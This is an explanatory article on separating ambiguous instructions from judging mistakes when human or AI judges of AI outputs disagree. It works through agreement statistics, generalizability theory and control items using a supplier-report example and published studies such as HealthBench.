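# Separating ambiguous instructions from judging mistakes when judges of AI outputs disagree

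## Why judges of AI outputs disagree

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of work that has no answer key, such as summarising news, answering medical questions and writing research reports. A judge is a person or an AI model that decides whether an AI output is good enough and gives a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a score from one to five. Many judges work from a rubric, the written criteria for judging the output. Large language models (LLMs) increasingly act as judges. Han and Kim (2026) observe in *Agreement Without Alignment* that LLMs score a large share of open-ended output, often in panels that combine models from several companies.

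Researchers use the verdicts to score AI systems. They also use them to score the judges, usually by comparing a judge's verdicts with an expert's. In experiments on AI oversight, the overseer is the judge being scored, and the expert's verdict is the reference answer.

In both uses, judges often reach different verdicts on the same output. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of ways to measure agreement, Artstein and Poesio allow that either some of the judges are wrong or the scheme they work from does not suit the material. It is seldom possible to tell which explanation applies from the verdicts alone.

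### Two hundred supplier reports

Suppose an AI agent writes 200 short reports, each on whether a supplier is financially sound. Two judges, A and B, pass or fail every report, and they disagree on 60 (30%). The brief has no rule on whether a report must end with a recommendation.

One of the 60 reports, about a packaging firm, has correct figures and sensible analysis but makes no recommendation. Judge A fails it because a report used to choose suppliers should include one. Judge B passes it because the task in the brief was to determine whether the firm is sound, and the report does that. Either judge could defend the verdict to the person who wrote the brief, who may well never have considered whether the report should include a recommendation.

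Another report, on a haulage firm, does end with a recommendation, so the gap in the brief doesn't matter here. But it gives the firm's debt as £2 million, when the accounts show £20 million. Judge A notices the error and fails the report. Judge B skims past the figure and passes the report, but would withdraw that verdict on seeing the mistake.

A *reading* is one reasonable interpretation of what the task or rubric asks for. Instructions have *specification ambiguity* when they allow two or more readings that can lead to different verdicts. The split over the packaging firm is an *interpretive disagreement*, because it arises from the judges following different readings. Judge B's verdict on the haulage firm is a *judging error*, a verdict that is wrong under the judge's own reading. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for people who label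 pairs of sentences. It uses "variation" for labels that differ for valid reasons and "error" for a label given for an invalid reason.

For both reports, the judges' disagreement would disappear if they followed the same reading of the instructions and applied it correctly. Changing only the reading, or only how the judges apply it, helps show whether the disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions or a judging mistake.

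- Correct every mistake but let each judge keep their own reading. The split over the packaging firm survives; the split over the haulage firm disappears, which marks it as error.
- Put both judges on one reading but leave their mistakes alone. Now the packaging split disappears and the haulage split survives.

If a split survives both changes made together, its cause lies elsewhere.

The test does not always give one answer. For example, a report might have no recommendation and also get the debt wrong. Judge A fails it for the missing recommendation, while Judge B overlooks the debt error and passes it. If B had caught the error, both judges would have failed the report. Both would also have failed it if they had been told that a recommendation was compulsory, even if B still missed the error. This split counts both as one that better instructions would remove and as one that better judging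 would remove, so the two counts can add up to more than 60. Judges can also agree despite these problems. If Judge A had missed the debt error and Judge B had caught it, both would have failed the report for unrelated reasons, and the record would show agreement.

Researchers can't directly observe whether judges would still have disagreed if the instructions had been clearer, so they estimate it, for instance by rewriting the instructions and having judges start again, including items with a settled answer, or asking judges to explain their decisions.

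### What counts as a reasonable reading

An interpretation counts as a reading of the brief only if a reasonable person could defend it. Suppose Judge B took "pass" to mean that the supplier is sound, and therefore failed every careful report on an unsound supplier. No reasonable person would defend that interpretation, so the verdicts that follow from it are errors, however consistently B applied it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues likewise list misunderstood instructions, along with accidental clicks, as examples of annotator error. Somebody still has to decide which interpretations are defensible, and the person who wrote the brief may be badly placed to do it because she knows what she meant.

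Instructions can also be unclear in more than one way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning but no exact boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which it begins to apply. The missing instruction about recommendations leaves two distinct options, as an ambiguous term does. "Financially sound" is vague, so two judges may agree on what it means and still disagree about whether it applies to a firm with thin reserves.

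Even wording that looks strict can be open to interpretation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient than human raters with top grades such as "Entirely accurate". On one dataset, an AI judge seldom gave the top grade for factuality, which the raters often chose. On another, all five AI judges gave the top grade for coherence to several answers that the human label put one level lower. The study did not test whether changing the wording would close the gap, so it does not show that the wording caused it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple predictor given only the rubric text could predict AI judges' verdicts better than chance. The paper takes this as a sign of variability and ambiguity in how people write rubrics. The result could also reflect how demanding the criteria are, since a demanding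 criterion will produce many fails even when its meaning is clear.

When an AI judge chooses one reading of an instruction, the choice is easy to miss because a verdict alone doesn't show the other possible meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how a model given a term with several legitimate meanings settles on one. They mention an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts" instead of reviewing each book manually.

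### Causes that fit neither class neatly

*Different information.* Judge A may have a supplier's latest accounts when Judge B has only the report. Even if both interpret the instructions the same way and reason correctly from what they have, they can disagree. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) gives an example from online moderation, where seeing the post that a comment replies to sometimes reverses the verdict on whether the comment is toxic. Differences in background knowledge can also cause disagreement. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which people read a phrase such as "possible early pneumonia" and rated how likely the doctor who wrote it thought the condition was. Raters with medical training gave higher ratings than lay raters. Artstein thinks the trained raters were probably closer to what the writers meant, so the lay raters were arguably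 wrong, though more care would not have helped them.

Judges can disagree because they have different values or tolerance for risk. Two judges may agree that a report needs adequate evidence but disagree about how much is adequate when a supplier's collapse would halt production. If the brief sets a threshold, one of them is wrong. If it doesn't, the disagreement starts to look like specification ambiguity, though that classification depends on how much one expects a brief to spell out. Trade-offs between criteria raise the same difficulty. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that define each criterion but have no rule for cases where one output wins on one criterion and loses on another. Six AI judges, run without extended reasoning, correctly handled all the control comparisons, in which one output dominated or the two were equal. But on 1,345 conflicts between criteria,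 they applied their own priorities and picked winners that the rubric did not support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge.

Some disagreements come from slips. A judge who means to click "fail" but clicks "pass" has given a wrong verdict under their own reading, so the slip is formally a judging error. However, it shows nothing about the judge's ability to assess suppliers, and a confirmation button would help more than training. AI models don't misclick, but some give different scores to the same item on different runs. When Han and Kim repeated their runs on news summaries, run-to-run disagreement ranged from near zero for one model to 0.246 for another.

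A judge may find both verdicts acceptable for a borderline report but have to choose one. Two such judges can choose differently without disagreeing about anything. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats forced choice as a source of variation separate from interpretation and error.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) has a longer list of categories for disagreements over toxicity ratings: differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. Some of the causes it covers also don't fit neatly into one category. For example, a rater whose beliefs change over the years may contradict an earlier verdict without having been careless either time.

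### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is the *disagreement rate*, the share of items on which two judges give different verdicts, here 30%. It doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two judges who tossed coins would agree on about half the reports. Chance agreement is higher when most items fall into one category. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if 95% of items belong to one category, chance yields 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than chance.

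*Cohen's kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha* correct for this, as two possible breakdowns of the 200 reports show. The proportions in the left-hand column match a worked example in Artstein and Poesio's survey.

| | Mixed quality | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 100 | 135 |
| Both judges fail | 40 | 5 |
| Only Judge A passes | 20 | 30 |
| Only Judge B passes | 40 | 30 |
| Disagreement rate | 30% | 30% |
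| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | −0.04 |

Kappa uses each judge's pass rate to estimate how often the two would agree by chance. In the left-hand column, Judge A passes 60% of the reports and Judge B passes 70%. If they gave verdicts at those rates regardless of the reports, both would pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and both would fail 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would agree on 54% by chance. They actually agree on 70%, which is 16 percentage points above chance out of a possible 46, so kappa is 16/46, or 0.35.

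Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from both judges' pooled verdicts. In the left-hand column, the pool contains 400 verdicts, 260 passes and 140 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from it differ with probability 2 × 260 × 140 / (400 × 399), or 0.456. The observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.456, or 0.34. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the judges agree less than expected by chance. The right-hand column has the same 60 splits, but its alpha is negative because nearly everything passes, which makes chance agreement high.

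Artstein reports that computational linguists tend to ask for values above 0.8. A value of 0.34 is poor by that standard, but not unusual for AI judges. Han and Kim's panel of five models reached an alpha of 0.375 on HealthBench, a benchmark in which judges decide whether an answer in a medical conversation meets a given criterion.

These figures don't show why the judges split. The table and every statistic computed from it would be the same if 50 of the 60 splits came from the missing instruction and 10 from mistakes, or the reverse. The imbalance in the left-hand column, where Judge B alone passes 40 reports and Judge A alone passes 20, doesn't settle the question either. It could arise because Judge A insists on recommendations or because Judge B skims past wrong figures.

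Computing agreement separately for different kinds of output helps a little. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies, with a respectable overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 for on-topic replies but 0.097 for off-topic ones, which made up about half the data. The supplier reports could show a similar gap if someone computed alpha separately for those with and without a recommendation. Low agreement among the reports without one would suggest that the missing instruction was causing the disagreement, but it wouldn't prove it, because an agent that forgets to recommend may also write reports that are harder to check.

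### What follows from the cause

Ambiguous instructions need to be clarified, while judging mistakes call for better judges or more help for the current ones. Confusing the two problems wastes money and can do harm. Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on ratings of word similarity and toxic comments. They provided extra context for items that left individual raters unsure, and guidelines drawn from group deliberation for items on which raters disagreed with one another. On the 10% of items where each problem was worst, context cut individual uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7% on the two tasks, and guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. But when they provided context for every item, disagreement between raters rose slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%.

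Better agreement does not prove that the problem is fixed, either. Han and Kim had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses that their AI judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 but did not bring them closer to the expert ratings. On the two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance. Judges can converge on a reading that the experts do not share, or keep making the same mistakes as one another.

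Suppose an oversight experiment treats Judge B as the overseer and uses Judge A's verdicts as the reference answers, and A makes no mistakes under A's own reading. Judge B then scores 70%. That score is a fair measure of B's ability if all 60 disagreements come from B's errors. But if they all come from the missing instruction, and B applied a different reading correctly throughout, then B made no errors, and a tool that helps overseers catch mistakes would have none to catch.

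## What the variance of ratings can and cannot separate

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, breaks down variation in scores by source: differences between the outputs, some judges being harsher than others, and particular judges treating particular outputs differently. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan wrote a textbook on it in 2001. The method can detect the pattern of scores that an ambiguous instruction produces, but a judging mistake can produce exactly the same pattern. For example, a judge who insists on a recommendation will differ from a colleague on the reports that lack one, whether the instruction is ambiguous or the judge is mistaken.

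### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose Judges A and B score four of the supplier reports from 0 to 10.

| Report | Judge A | Judge B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Bakery | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Dairy | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Printer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item effect + judge effect + judge-by-item interaction + residual

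The item effect is how far an item's average rating is from the overall mean, and the judge effect is how far a judge's average is from that mean. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) defines the effects this way for people answering test questions. The *judge-by-item interaction* is variation from particular judges treating particular items differently, beyond what the judges' general leniency and the items' general quality explain. The residual is whatever variation remains, such as that caused by a judge's brief lapse of attention.

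Judge A gave the bakery a 3. The overall mean is 6, and the bakery's average and Judge A's average are each one point below it, so the predicted score is 4, which leaves −1. The dairy's average is three points above the mean, so the prediction for A is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. A gave it a 9, which leaves +1. The judges agree about the dairy, but something is left over because A was less severe there than usual.

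A *variance component* is the variance of one of these effects across all the items or judges the study is meant to represent. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan explains the component for test takers as the variance of their average scores over every task and rater the investigator would accept. In his data, this component was 0.298 and the component for raters was 0.003, so raters hardly differed in average severity.

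The usual way to estimate the components begins with a mean square for each source:

- *Reports.* The effects are 0, −1, 3 and −2, and their squares add up to 14. Each average rests on two scores, which makes 28. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of reports, gives 9.33.
- *Judges.* The effects are −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. Each average rests on four scores, which makes 8, and dividing by 1 leaves 8.
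- *Leftovers.* All eight are 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 8. Dividing by 3 × 1 gives 2.67.

The leftover variation also inflates the other two mean squares, so it has to be subtracted from them. The report component is (9.33 − 2.67)/2, or 3.33, the judge component is (8 − 2.67)/4, or 1.33, and the leftover component is 2.67. The reports account for 45% of the total variance, the judges' general severity for 18% and the leftover variation for 36%. The severity estimate comes from comparing only two judges, so a real study would need more.

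Researchers mostly use these figures for planning. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, describe how a G study first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, and a D study then works out which mix of tasks and raters would give dependable scores.

### Why each judge has to score twice

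The 2.67 combines the interaction with the residual. Judge A might score the bakery report low every time or might have done so only this once, and one score can't show which. Song and colleagues had the same limitation when two human and seven AI raters scored student essays. Their component for particular raters treating particular students' tasks differently also included the residual. Anand (2026) notes in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the noise in a study of AI judges can't be calculated from one run per judge and output.

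A second round of scoring separates the interaction from the residual. If A and B give the four reports the same scores a month later, the residual is zero and the whole 2.67 is interaction. Suppose instead that Judge B lowers the foundry's score from 8 to 4 and the bakery's from 7 to 3, and all the other scores stay the same. The residual is then 2.00, and the estimated interaction falls to −0.33, which analysts would treat as zero.

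Repeated ratings measure a judge's consistency only if the judge rates the output again each time. Anand planned three runs for every combination of judge and output, but the service that relayed the requests stored its earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies. The residual was therefore zero, which would have made every AI judge look perfectly consistent.

### Ambiguity and error can produce identical scores

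Each column of the next table has two possible explanations. The first is that the foundry and bakery reports lack a recommendation. The second is that both reports leave the firm's leases out of its debts, although the brief asks for all debts and the accounting rules count leases as debts.

| | Judge B repeats every score | Judge B lowers two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Report component | 3.33 | 5.33 |
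| Judge component | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Judge-by-item interaction | 2.67 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 2.00 |
| Explanation by ambiguity | A always requires a recommendation and B never does | B requires a recommendation only the second time |
| Explanation by error | B wrongly believes that leases are not debts | B overlooks the missing leases the first time and notices them the second |

A judge with a stable reading produces the same interaction as one with a stable false belief, and a judge who wavers between two readings produces the same residual as one who is careless once. Because the scores are identical in both cases, variance components, like agreement statistics, can't be used to separate ambiguity from error. Adding judges, reports or repeats makes the estimates more precise but doesn't show whether each score was right under the judge's own reading.

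Ambiguity can also appear in the other components, depending partly on which reports and judges are in the study. If all four reports lacked a recommendation, Judge A would mark all four down, and the difference in reading would look like general severity. If both judges required a recommendation, their shared reading would lower the reports' averages without creating any disagreement.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses different names for these parts. Level noise is variation in judges' average severity and corresponds to the judge component. Pattern noise is the judge-by-item interaction. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's verdicts on the same item at different times, and it makes up the residual in a study with repeated ratings. The table shows that pattern noise doesn't always reflect legitimate differences of interpretation and that occasion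 noise doesn't always reflect mistakes.

### Physicians judging medical answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met the benchmark's 34 criteria. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

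Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so general severity mattered little. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, mostly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement instead of verdicts, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance.

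They interpret that residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But it must also include differences between cases, because their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If two physicians agree that one answer is good and another is bad, the difference between the answers still goes into the residual. In the published figures, two physicians disagree on a case about 22% of the time, and for pass-or-fail verdicts the variance within a case is half that, or 0.11. The residual is 0.148. After an allowance for the small physician component, roughly 0.04 of the residual, or more than a quarter, comes from differences between cases that physicians tended to judge the same way.

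The study also looked for causes of disagreement, using labels that physicians had given to the conversations in a separate exercise.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate | Odds of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

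The contrast suggests that physicians can agree that a question has no certain answer and still agree on how well an AI system handled it. They disagree more when they have to guess what the patient meant or left out. But these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The quality of the answer explained about 3.0%. Physicians agreed most on clearly good or bad answers and less on borderline ones.

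The labels describe gaps in the patient's conversation, not in the criteria for judging the answer, so they do not directly measure specification ambiguity. The gaps were also not assigned at random, so conversations with missing context may be harder to judge for other reasons.

The number of graders limits the study further. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so a typical dispute is a one-to-one tie, with no majority to suggest which verdict is unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether a verdict was a settled view or a passing one. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined a biopsy with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual, but they have no repeat verdicts to check this.

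Adding a term for particular physicians treating particular criteria differently split the criterion's share in half and didn't change the residual. That term would include both a physician's consistent reading of a criterion and a consistent mistake about it.

### AI judges with repeated runs

Repeat verdicts are easy to collect from AI judges, so recent studies can separately estimate sources of variance that are combined in the HealthBench data. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese-language student essays from 0 to 1,000, with each judge scoring every essay three times.

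| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Essays and the prompts they answer | 60.2% |
| Judges' general severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-prompt interaction | 1.0% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |

The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Severity played a much larger role here than among the HealthBench physicians, although differences in severity have less room to show in pass-or-fail verdicts than on a thousand-point scale. Adjusting each judge's scores to match human marks on 100 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The adjustment removes a judge's general severity but not disagreements about particular essays.

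The 14.3% is an estimate of pattern noise after removing variation between runs. It could come from judges weighing the official marking criteria differently, or from judges making the same mistakes about the same essays in every run. Sunkavalli deliberately chose essays from across the range of human marks and notes that a different sample would change the proportions.

Much of an AI judge's occasion noise, unlike a person's, comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, and tests at zero indicated that the setting had produced between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature doesn't make the brief clearer. An AI judge that used to switch between two readings may settle on one, which would move the variation caused by the ambiguity out of the residual and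 into the judge effect or the interaction.

Three runs are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of items but not to describe a single item well. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to choose between two closely matched answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's majority verdict. Some questions produced the same choice every time, while on one question 56% of runs differed from the most common outcome. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

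When the purpose of judging is to compare AI systems, a stable interaction also limits what more data can achieve. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments and treated the system as the thing being measured. If a single judge scores an unlimited number of outputs, the reliability of the comparison can rise no higher than

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from the judge favouring particular systems. More outputs average out the other errors, but they don't change that preference. On prompts from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the six current models among them. Adding judges raises the limit, but it also averages over their readings without revealing whether they had different ones.

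### Reliability coefficients from a single judge

Some older reliability statistics are appealing for AI evaluation because they need only one judge, one round of scoring and no reference answers. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that this is also why they cannot isolate the judge's effect on the ratings. With one judge and one prompt, nothing about the judging varies, so none of the measured variance can be attributed to the judge alone.

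Zhu tested this on short science answers built to include or omit specific points. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against ten points and was wrong on 4.72% of them. One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. The match was partly luck, because the model's mistakes clustered in a way that raised KR-20. But in simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality.

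The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy are also easy to mistake for the share of correct decisions. The first compares squared distances from the pass mark, and the second treats the ten points as a sample from a longer checklist. With a pass mark of five points, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but the dependability index was 0.600 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812. Error-free verdicts scored lower on both, at 0.543 and 0.781. The test used one model and answers to only 13 questions, but the argument about what the statistics measure doesn't depend on which model does the judging.

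The same caution applies to percentages of variance. If the 200 supplier reports were more alike in quality, the interaction would account for a larger share of the variance even if the judges disagreed exactly as before. A study that compares two briefs should therefore report the amount of variance from the interaction as well as its share of the total.

### Varying the wording of the brief

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either correct answers for comparison or deliberate variation in how the judging is done. To detect ambiguity, it is natural to vary the wording of the instructions. In generalizability theory, a condition that a study varies, such as the judge or the occasion, is called a *facet*, and the wording of the instructions can be one too.

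Both judges could score the four reports twice, first under the original brief and then with an added sentence saying that a recommendation is optional. If Judge A had marked the foundry and bakery reports down for lacking a recommendation, A's scores for them would rise to 8 and 7, and the interaction would fall from 2.67 to zero. If the gap came from Judge B's false belief about leases, the added sentence would not affect the scores, and the interaction would stay at 2.67. The second round of scores would therefore separate two explanations that fit the first round equally well.

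Most studies of prompt wording vary the phrasing while trying to keep the meaning the same, which answers a different question. Zhu's proposed design would have a judge assess 210 answers using three paraphrases of the same instruction. In simulations, it detected the effect of phrasing on average, even for a judge that never changed its verdict under a fixed prompt. But single studies were unreliable because three phrasings allow very few comparisons. For that judge, the true variance component was 0.175, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183.

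*Knowledge without Wisdom* also makes the prompt a facet, but its three versions are prompting strategies, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It attributes little variance to them or to their interactions with the model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts to find wording that makes AI judges agree more. It examined six features, such as how the prompt describes the judge's role and whether it gives an order or makes a statement, and found that none consistently raised agreement between models. Neither result counts against clarifying a brief, because rephrasing an instruction doesn't add a missing rule.

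Rewording a brief can change how judges rate, even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan found that switching to a prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of tested cases. In Sunkavalli's study, a paraphrased rubric left the judges' order of severity largely intact in Portuguese but not in English. If the interaction shrinks under the clarified brief, the new wording alone may therefore explain part of the change. A third version that rewords the original but keeps the gap about recommendations would show how much.

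Someone also has to decide which wordings belong in the comparison. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, says that the investigator decides which conditions make up a facet, and that another investigator may reasonably choose differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges with typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats any restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. By that standard, adding a rule about recommendations creates a new instrument, so the comparison shows how much judges disagree under each of two briefs. It reveals ambiguity in the original brief only if a reasonable judge could already have read the added rule into it.

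In Anand's results, replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt template, scale and reference answers raised the share of variance due to the AI systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. All three changed together, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. Reference answers can prevent mistakes as well as settle what the task requires.

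A clearer brief can do the same. If the new version also mentioned that leases count as debts, Judge B's error would disappear, and the smaller interaction would look like evidence that the original brief was ambiguous. Control items, whose correct verdict is the same under every reasonable reading, can be used to check for this. If judges also disagree less on these items, the new brief is probably preventing mistakes too.

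## Estimating the error rate from items with a settled answer

A control item has the same correct answer under every reasonable reading of the instructions, so a judge who gets it wrong has made a mistake. Researchers can mix control items into the real work to estimate how often judges err and how many splits those mistakes would cause. Any splits beyond that number suggest conflicting readings. The weak point is that control items tend to be easier than the items judges disagree about.

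### Making control items

The simplest method is to plant an error. For example, a researcher can take a sound supplier report that ends with a recommendation and change the firm's debt from £20 million to £2 million. The report should then fail however a judge reads the brief. Researchers can also list the possible readings of the brief and pick existing reports that get the same verdict under all of them. A third option is to copy an ambiguous report and change only what makes it ambiguous, for example by adding a recommendation to the report on the packaging firm.

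The set needs items that should pass as well as items that should fail. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six AI judges on records of AI agents using electronic health records. The test included 193 correct records and 416 faulty copies, each with one added error, such as a skipped lab test or a dose ten times too high. The judges assessed the originals and the copies separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty copies. If the test had included only faulty copies, the judges would have seemed to catch more than half of the errors.

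Ghafouri therefore took the share of pairs in which a judge flagged only the faulty record and subtracted the share in which the judge flagged only the correct one. The result was close to zero for judges who saw only the answer and 0.75 for judges who saw the full record. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, similarly counts a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and not the original. Its four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

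### Checking that the answer is settled

Ghafouri used a record as a correct original only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked details such as the patient's identity and the dose. The faulty copies need checking too, because people may disagree about whether an error matters.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI answers to medical questions. A program checked the edits, and an LLM checked that each error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. Two of twelve clinical reviewers then examined each of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of pairs. Agreement rose to 84% when four types of error were excluded, including overconfidence and sending patients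 to emergency care unnecessarily. Errors of those types make poor control items if the judge has to decide whether an answer is clinically acceptable, because reviewers often disagree about whether they matter. A supplier report that gives a debt of £20 million as £20.1 million would have the same problem.

The rubric can also leave a planted error open to interpretation. Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics of three medical benchmarks often gave the original and altered answers the same score, mostly because no criterion covered the altered fact. A judge who applies such a rubric literally can pass the altered answer without making a mistake. Ghafouri's study included a review of 40 verdicts that had called faulty records safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Those judges may have reasoned badly, or they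 may have thought a wrong value was not necessarily unsafe.

Control items should look like the rest of the work and appear in random order, because a judge who recognises one may take extra care with it. A person who sees both an item and its edited twin may notice the edit, so it is safer to give them to different people or leave a long gap between them. An AI judge with no memory of earlier items doesn't have this problem, but it may still react to signs of editing. Ghafouri tested for this with 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields or adding a trailing zero, and found that they made little difference.

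### Calculating the share of conflicting readings

Suppose researchers mix 40 control items in with the 200 supplier reports. Judges A and B get 4 of their 80 verdicts on the control items wrong, so the estimated error rate, *e*, is 5%.

If both judges err independently at this rate, errors alone split them whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Either judge can be the one who errs, so the probability is

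*q* = 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

Let *d* be the share of reports on which the judges' readings imply opposite verdicts. On those reports, the judges split unless exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. On the other reports, they split only if exactly one of them errs, which has probability *q*. The overall disagreement rate, *D*, is therefore

*D* = *d*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *d*)*q*

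Solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*D* − *q*) / (1 − 2*q*)

With *D* at 30%, *d* is 0.205/0.81, or about 25%, which is about 51 of the 200 reports. The judges would split on about 46 of them and agree on the other 5 because one judge made a mistake. Errors alone would account for the remaining 14 splits.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form to correct the share of answers that an AI judge marks as right. The formula comes from a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In this report, the "test" is whether the judges split, and the "condition" is a conflict between their readings.

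### How precise the estimate is

Four wrong verdicts in 80 give a 95% interval for *e* of about 2% to 12%. The next table shows how much the results change with the true rate within that range, and adds two higher rates for comparison.

| Error rate (*e*) | Splits expected from errors alone (*q*) | Reports with conflicting readings (*d*) | Splits on reports with conflicting readings | Splits on other reports |
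|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 28% | 54 | 6 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 25% | 46 | 14 |
| 12% | 21.1% | 15% | 24 | 36 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 9% | 14 | 46 |
| 18.4% | 30% | 0% | 0 | 60 |

If *e* is 2%, nearly all the splits come from reports with conflicting readings, but if it is 12%, most come from mistakes. The real uncertainty is greater, because the interval leaves out chance variation in the 30% and is calculated as if the 80 verdicts were independent, although they cover only 40 items. Narrowing the interval for *e* to about 3% to 7% would take roughly 450 verdicts, so the two judges would need more control items than there are real reports.

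Published corrections have the same difficulty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an automatic scorer's comparison of two versions of an AI system, using 48 items with known answers for each version. The correction reduced the estimated difference from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so it was no longer clear which version was better.

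High error rates make the calculation less stable. The denominator, 1 − 2*q*, equals (1 − 2*e*)², which is 0.81 when *e* is 5% but 0.16 when it is 30%. At the higher rate, a one-point mistake in the measured disagreement rate would shift *d* by about six points. If *q* is greater than *D*, the formula gives a negative share. This could happen by chance or because the judges err more often on control items than on real ones.

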